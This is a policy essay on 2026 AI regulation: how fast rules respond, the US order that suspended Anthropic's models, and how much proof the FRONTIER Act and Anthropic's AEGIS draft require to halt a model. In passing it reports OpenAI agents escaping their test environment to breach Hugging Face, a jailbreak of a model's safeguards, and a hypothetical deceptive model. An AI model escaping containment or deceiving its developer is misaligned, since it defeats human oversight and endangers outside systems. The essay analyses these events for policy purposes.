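Their advice assumes, among other things, that safety practices are still young, that developers are best placed to invent better ones, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators and outside bodies to watch closely how companies apply the principles, and governments to hire the necessary experts urgently. They accept that more detailed rules may be better if these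 assumptions are wrong.

Some of the assumptions have already weakened. Classifiers that block help with biological weapons are no longer new, so on this reasoning a requirement to use them could now be written as a detailed rule.

Without close oversight, a company can meet a general duty by doing very little. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a document that describes its practices in cursory terms. The Great American AI Act would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents and change it by regulation.

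The EU went into more detail. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. These duties are broadly worded, so a voluntary code of practice, which experts drafted with companies and civil society groups, spells out how to meet them. The authorities can revise the code without amending the act, though companies that haven't signed it may show compliance in another way.

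In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that lawmakers concentrate too much on the content of rules and too little on the institutions that produce them. One institution she discusses is a regulatory market, in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve them. The Great American AI Act would adopt a little of this approach by requiring its auditors to hold a federal licence, which they could lose for using obsolete methods. Congress would not have to know in 2026 which tests will matter in 2028, but officials would have to recognise when a test had become obsolete.

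### The European standards that were not ready

The EU also left much of the detail for high-risk systems to standards bodies, the organisations that write technical specifications for products such as lifts and toys. The AI Act requires a hiring system, for example, to be suitably accurate and robust. A European standard is meant to set out how a company can demonstrate this, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply. Engineers can revise a standard without a parliament having to amend the law.

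The Commission asked for the standards in 2023, but they weren't ready in time for the duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

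The Commission had wanted the duties to apply a few months after it confirmed that the standards were available, and no later than the dates above. Legislators chose a "fixed timeline" instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but as with the old date, if the standards are late, the EU will have to either amend the law again or let the duties apply before companies know how to meet them.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus changed little of substance, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". People who think the act is about right can object to the delay for a different reason, since it did not follow from any finding that hiring or policing systems were safer than expected.

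The omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models, which have applied since August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, as scheduled. The EU could keep to this schedule partly because companies had a code of practice to work from.

### Revising rules outside AI

Few governments have built revision into their rules from the start. In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen published a survey of what they called planned adaptation in American environmental, health and safety regulation. To qualify, a programme had to revise its rules when relevant knowledge appeared and take steps to produce that knowledge. They examined 32 programmes and found five that qualified.

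This test is demanding, and a review clause alone would not meet it. SB 53 meets about half of it, because companies' reports produce some evidence but nobody has to revise anything in response. The EU's rules for frontier models come closer, because the AI Office can require information from developers and the Commission can change the threshold.

American air-quality standards are the usual example of success. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. Congress set the goal of protecting public health with an adequate margin of safety and let the agency set the limits. In 1997, the agency set an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles, which penetrate deep into the lungs. It lowered the limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9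 in 2024, as studies found harm at lower levels. It has also relaxed a standard, raising the limit for smog from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million in 1979.

But the agency has often missed its deadlines. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after environmental groups had sued to force a review. A review date works much better if somebody can sue when officials ignore it. SB 53 gives outsiders no obvious way to make the legislature act on a recommendation.

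In drug regulation, the rules stay much the same, but each drug moves through them as the evidence accumulates, from a few dozen volunteers to trials with hundreds or thousands of patients and then to general sale. Nobody has to amend a law when a trial fails. The US Food and Drug Administration also lets companies sell some drugs on early signs of benefit, provided they run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

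Withdrawing an approval is harder than granting one on early evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on early evidence in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the agency's decision and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Since late 2022, the agency has been able to require that the confirmatory trial start before approval. An AI regulator that allowed models to be released in stages would need a similar power to make developers produce the next piece of evidence, and it would need to act on a bad result in less than four years.

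### How long AI rules have taken

The table shows the time from a finding or warning to the first binding duty in response to it. Choosing the starting point requires some judgement.

| Finding or warning | First binding duty | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes duties for high-risk uses of AI, April 2021 | Duties for stand-alone systems, due December 2027 | 79 months |
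| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 32 months |
| "Frontier AI Regulation" calls for safety standards and more information for regulators, July 2023 | SB 53's disclosure duties, January 2026 | 30 months |
| NTIA recommends compulsory independent audits, March 2024 | Illinois audits, due in 2028 | At least 45 months |
| The California report recommends disclosure, June 2025 | SB 53's disclosure duties, January 2026 | 6 months |
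| xAI's chatbot Grok produces sexual images of real people, around January 2026 | EU ban on such systems, December 2026 | 11 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US export-control order against Anthropic, June 2026 | 2 months |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, July 2026 | No new duty by early December 2026 | Nearly 5 months so far |

SB 53 appears twice because it looks fast or slow depending on the starting date. California turned its experts' advice into a legal duty in six months, but that advice came almost two years after researchers had made a similar case, and after an earlier bill was vetoed.

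Four of the six general rules took, or will have taken, about two and a half years or more. METR found that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubled every seven months in the years up to early 2025. At that rate, it would grow about twentyfold in 30 months. New models now appear much more often than new rules. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, was selling Fable 5 by June, and released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Even a delegated act, meant to be the EU's quick route, allows three months for objections, about as long as a model now stays at the top of the range.

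Two kinds of legal change were faster. The EU added its ban on "nudifier" systems to an amendment already moving through the legislature, and the harm was visible and specific. The American order against Anthropic took only two months because the government used powers it already had. But those powers cover exports, so the order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock objects that the government improvised, gave the company no due process, and relied on authority that might not survive in court.

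A government can prepare for changes in the evidence without deciding in advance how to respond. Winter and Bullock want it to avoid heavy rules for now, but to collect information, hire experts and acquire flexible legal powers at almost any cost, since the money comes from taxpayers and the work barely slows innovation. Their proposal, which they call radical optionality, applies the idea of option value to the government itself. A government can choose a rule quickly only if it already has people who understand the evidence. Recruiting them and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious will probably be late.

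The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models. But the centre might not use new money or powers well, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally sounded sceptical about AI safety. Bullock would create the powers anyway, so that they exist if the politics change.

### Do AI rules only tighten?

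So far, AI rules have been fairly easy to weaken, though opponents of early rules often say that regulation only grows. Winter and Bullock, who want some regulation, also think regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect.

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The new law relies mostly on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The EU's omnibus postponed duties, but it also took most AI-enabled machinery out of the act's high-risk rules and ended the requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost compulsory outside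 audits during the legislative process.

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department planned to make developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. This was one of the lightest rules anyone had proposed. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so the government lost this source of evidence just as the models were becoming more capable.

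Legislators have tightened AI rules as well as weakened them. Illinois added audits to the Californian model, and the EU omnibus that delayed the high-risk duties also added a ninth banned practice. AI rules can therefore move in either direction, at least while they are new. Most of the rules that legislators weakened had not yet taken effect, so few companies had spent much on complying and no inspectors' jobs depended on them. A rule in force for ten years may be much harder to remove.

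The record better supports the opposite complaint, that rules come too late. Most of the statutes in the table came several generations of models after the warning. No catastrophe has occurred in the gap, so the delay has done less harm than the pessimists feared, but nobody knew that when setting the timetable.

Governments can revise AI rules and have done so, but mostly for reasons other than new evidence about risk. Legislators loosened rules because standards were late, companies objected to the cost, or a new president disliked the old one's policy. None of these changes rested mainly on a finding that the danger was smaller than people had thought.

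## How much proof should be needed to stop a model?

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's most capable models off the market for nineteen days, and no law specified how much proof the government needed.

Earlier that month, on 2 June, Trump had seemed to promise something milder when he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the review covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in the section on this review authorised compulsory licensing or clearance.

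Ten days later Anthropic received a letter invoking export-control powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, although the letter did not require a general shutdown, as the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out.

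The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find without a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that a standard under which one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

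By then OpenAI had also accepted limits. On 26 June, at the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think this should become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. A company that has just watched the government shut down a competitor's model is not really free to refuse a voluntary review. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. The administration reportedly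 finished its review framework in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner noted in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Just Security had predicted that the courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that no statute authorized. The administration avoided testing this in court by using export controls against one company and making a request to another, and both complied.

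### Did the evidence justify the order?

The public knows the government's evidence only through Anthropic, which had an incentive to make it sound weak. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the evidence did not justify the order. The jailbreak added little to what people could already do with another company's model, so it failed the test of marginal risk. The order also fitted the problem badly, because a jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners. The government could also have first asked Anthropic to block the technique.

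The best argument for the order is that Fable 5 was unusually powerful. Britain's AI Security Institute had watched an earlier Mythos model take over a simulated company network, and only safeguards kept the public from using such abilities. A gap in those safeguards matters more than the same gap in a weaker model's, and someone who can extract minor flaws might, with persistence, extract serious ones. That was a good reason to investigate urgently. But the government and other testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

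Anthropic's warning about halting all releases applies only to a crude version of the standard. If the government recalled a model only when a jailbreak unlocked something dangerous that no other public model offered, most releases could go ahead.

The limit on GPT-5.6 needed less proof than the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's product. Delaying a new model for two weeks disrupts nobody's existing work, but Anthropic said it had already deployed its product to hundreds of millions of people.

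### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would replace this improvisation with a procedure. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
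- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must register with the government, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed independent evaluator.

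The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan. The evaluator has the harder job of judging whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given how likely and how large each is. The evaluator would report at least every six months. If it decided a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

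The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model with or without a referral. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons, and it lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must state in each order what would end it.

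An order can restrict a model without shutting it down. It can apply only to certain users or uses, or let the model run only with particular safeguards. It can also restrict a company's internal use, which would have mattered at OpenAI in July, when an unreleased model began the breach of Hugging Face.

A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill does not define. The Secretary also makes the final decision, and so judges whether their own evidence is adequate. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington can then set aside the final order if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", a test of whether the decision was reasonable,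 not whether the judge would have made it.

Under these rules, the Secretary could still have kept Fable 5 off the market for the nineteen days of the June episode, since a provisional order can last 45 days. There would have been hardly any chance of a court stepping in. But the government would have had to state its reasons in writing and send the order to Congress within three days. At a hearing, it would have had to show Anthropic all the information it had relied on.

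The bill creates some odd incentives. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the department has published relevant methods, so the department can avoid this duty by publishing none. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who claimed a smaller or more distant danger might therefore still be free to use export controls.

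The power also does not cover every dangerous model. Officials must review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years, but they can only raise it. That makes sense if computing gets cheaper and harmless models start to exceed the threshold, but not if better methods make smaller models dangerous. Outside estimates did not place even Claude Mythos Preview above the threshold.

### Anthropic's draft

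Under the AEGIS Act, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn, the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other agency could suspend a model on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. CNA reports that an independent evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The enumerated risks are a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's control.

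Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who read the leaked text and found further hurdles in it. The head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to that view. The judge would also have to consider the harm a restriction would do to the developer, but the draft includes no matching instruction in favour of restricting the model.

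| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | The Secretary of Commerce, with or without a referral from an evaluator | The Commerce Department makes the case and a federal judge decides |
| What they must show | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of the same size from a listed source and, on Calvin's reading, that no alternative would prevent it |
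| Who bears the burden | The Secretary, at a hearing held after the provisional order if the developer asks for one | The department, before the suspension |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable | No fixed period reported |
| Who reviews it | The Secretary first, then a federal court once there is a final order | The judge, before the model stops |

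### What "imminent" lets in and keeps out

Both texts depend on the word "imminent", which most people would take to mean that the harm is about to happen. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so on a literal reading the risk must be present or near, but the harm need not be. A theatre with no fire exits presents a risk tonight, even if no fire starts for ten years. On this reading, almost any material risk of catastrophe from a model already in use is imminent. A developer's lawyers would argue that Congress must have meant the word to exclude something. Three hypothetical findings show how much the outcome depends on which reading a court accepts.

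Suppose a trial finds that 25% of novices using a new model complete the core steps of making a virus, compared with 5% of those with only the internet. The model is on sale without classifiers, and nobody is known to have misused it. Under the literal reading of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act at once and could let the model stay on sale if the developer added classifiers. Under the stricter reading, there would be no emergency until somebody seemed close to making a weapon.

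Anthropic's draft would probably keep this model on the market, because the department could not point to a planned attack and the developer could argue that classifiers were an alternative to suspension. That argument would be good if someone could order the developer to use classifiers. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, also quoted by Mowshowitz, finds that the draft gives the government almost no power to write such rules.

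The word "imminent" is badly suited to a steady danger. Experts surveyed in 2025 feared that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%. If a single model caused that increase, leaving it on sale for 90 days would mean about 300 extra expected deaths. But the chance of such an epidemic in those 90 days would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points, and few judges would call that imminent.

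In the second case, an agent leaves its test environment and logs in to another company's server but does no damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still have to report this within 72 hours as a loss of control. If the developer were in the top tier, the government could also order an immediate assessment. Anthropic's draft also requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

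Stopping the model needs more evidence, because a harmless escape does not by itself show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The decision should depend on what else the agent could have done and on whether the developer plans to run the test again. OpenAI let its tests resume on 7 July 2026, and its agents got out again the next day. An order barring such tests until the environment was secure would have been narrow and easy to defend under the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could halt internal use only if the department first proved that a catastrophe was imminent.

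The third finding is only an argument. A respected researcher argues that any model trained in a certain way will eventually deceive its developer, but no experiment has tested this. Neither bill would allow a lasting suspension in this case, because a final order under the FRONTIER Act needs a factual basis and the judge in Anthropic's draft would want evidence of a near and specific danger. A Secretary who found the argument convincing could still issue a provisional order, and the model might be off the market for a month before a hearing ended the order.

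People who fear hidden misalignment may think theory is the only warning they will get. Under the FRONTIER Act, their arguments could influence the evaluator, who weighs risks against benefits and does not have to find that the danger is imminent. But a poor assessment would not automatically stop a model. The developer would have to respond to the evaluator's recommendations, and later regulations would specify when it had to carry them out.

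The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 has a more useful definition of imminent danger, as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. The ordinary procedure under the FRONTIER Act gives a developer 14 days to answer an evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator another seven to say whether the answer is good enough. If the company in the first example could and would add classifiers within those three weeks, an emergency order might be unnecessary. If it planned to publish the model's weights on Monday, the danger would be imminent even if an attack were years away, because no later order could recall the copies.

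### Should a larger danger need less proof?

Both proposals set a minimum size of harm, but neither varies the required proof with the size of harms above it. Suppose that withdrawing a popular model for 90 days would cost its developer and customers $2 billion. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the suspension costs more than it saves, even if it is certain to prevent the disaster. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the suspension is worthwhile when its chance of preventing the disaster is above 2%. For a $1 trillion disaster, the threshold is 0.2%. A court that considered only whether the danger was imminent could easily refuse the suspension in the last two cases.

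The FRONTIER Act's test for evaluators weighs the probability of harm against its magnitude, but the Act's emergency power does not use that test. There is good reason to be wary of extending the test to that power, because nobody can reliably tell a 0.2% chance of an AI catastrophe from a 0.02% chance, and an official allowed to act on such numbers could stop almost any model. A law could guard against this by first requiring observed evidence, such as a measured ability or an incident, and only then accepting a lower probability when the potential harm is larger.

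A shorter suspension disrupts less, but if the danger is steady, it also prevents less harm, so it does not automatically need less proof. It can, however, give testers time to investigate. If two weeks of work would show whether a jailbreak unlocks anything serious, a two-week restriction may be sensible on evidence too weak to support a longer one.

### Too hard to stop, or too easy?

Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft would leave people less protected than existing law does. The draft sets a high bar for the federal government to suspend a model, and it also appears to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend one to prevent an imminent catastrophe. This could matter soon, because Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI want a court to bar further testing of advanced models until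 there are adequate safeguards.

Bullock is less hostile. He credits Anthropic with proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" when other leading developers had not, and prefers some of its provisions on auditors to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he thinks the bill is weaker than the Act overall, mainly in its rulemaking and emergency power, and that new bills should go further than the Act because politics has moved towards safety since July. He also sees why someone who takes safety seriously might want a weaker emergency power, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a strong one.

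Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company with much the same point. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and could be abused, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He compared the arrangement to urgent action on workplace or chemical dangers. But he accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody could use the power when needed. He also promised changes to make clear that states would keep an important role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

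Cimino added that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That seems to conflict with press accounts, in which the draft bars every other agency from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, the government could avoid the careful procedure Anthropic proposed and repeat what it did in June without going to a judge.

Mowshowitz thinks a model should be suspended before the case is argued, because some mistakes with frontier AI can never be undone. He notes that even the workplace law lets the government obtain a temporary court order without notifying the employer. His approach is better for a danger that could become irreversible within days, because a government could repay the money a company loses in a wrongful suspension, but nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control.

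His case is weaker where the evidence is slow and disputed, as it usually is with biological uplift. If a trial took eight months, a judge who spends two weeks examining it adds little delay. A bill could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary stop a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. Neither proposal does this, since the FRONTIER Act lets a provisional order run for 45 days and Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval from the start.

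### Who produces the evidence?

A standard of proof is useful only if somebody can gather the proof. Under both proposals, much of it would come from evaluators working for the companies they evaluate. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator a developer picked may be the government's only source of information inside the company. An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason not to find an imminent risk, even if its fee is fixed, because the developer may hire someone else next year.

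The FRONTIER Act deals with this mainly through licensing. An evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money comes from. It can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected. The risk of losing its licence gives it a reason to be strict, though it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

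Anthropic's draft only requires evaluators to register. Bullock expects that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Developers could pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. In June, Anthropic suggested paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random, which would remove much of their incentive to please the developer. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

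Evaluators need access as much as independence. The FRONTIER Act entitles them to see unredacted records and to have access to staff and systems, and requires them to describe any limits the company imposes. Bullock thinks Anthropic's draft does better on access, though he sees constitutional problems with its wording. Under the draft, auditors would also work continuously, so they would be more likely to notice a problem between formal reports.

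The government would still need its own experts to judge what the evaluators sent. The June executive order provided for classified tests of models' hacking abilities, but not for tests of loss of control or help with biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the Secretary could issue an order over that official's objection.

Licensed evaluators would also not be available immediately. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable evaluator was licensed to hire one. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the first compulsory assessment might not have begun until about the middle of 2028. The emergency power has no such delay, so for a year or more the Secretary could stop models without any licensed evaluator to supply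 or check the evidence.

Secrecy makes that evidence harder to judge. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government must keep some tests classified, but argues that it can publish the thresholds that trigger a review. Export rules did this for encryption. Companies could look up the key length that brought a product under export control, while officials kept their methods secret. A published threshold would also let outsiders check whether the government treated companies with similar models alike.

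### The bills in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong. The act would override new state rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. In November, Trahan outlined a rewrite that would leave stronger state laws in force.

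Anthropic's AEGIS Act has not been introduced in Congress. In November, Baker Botts described it as an early, private draft, and Anthropic has said it will revise the parts on state law.

A third proposal comes from two Republican senators, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, and a Democratic senator, Amy Klobuchar. In September, Semafor called it the only viable option before 2027 and reported that the senators might introduce it within about a week. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The senators had not released the text, so nobody outside the negotiations could say how much proof it would require. According to a Punchbowl report relayed by the financial news service Newsquawk, the senators were close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put their deal on hold.
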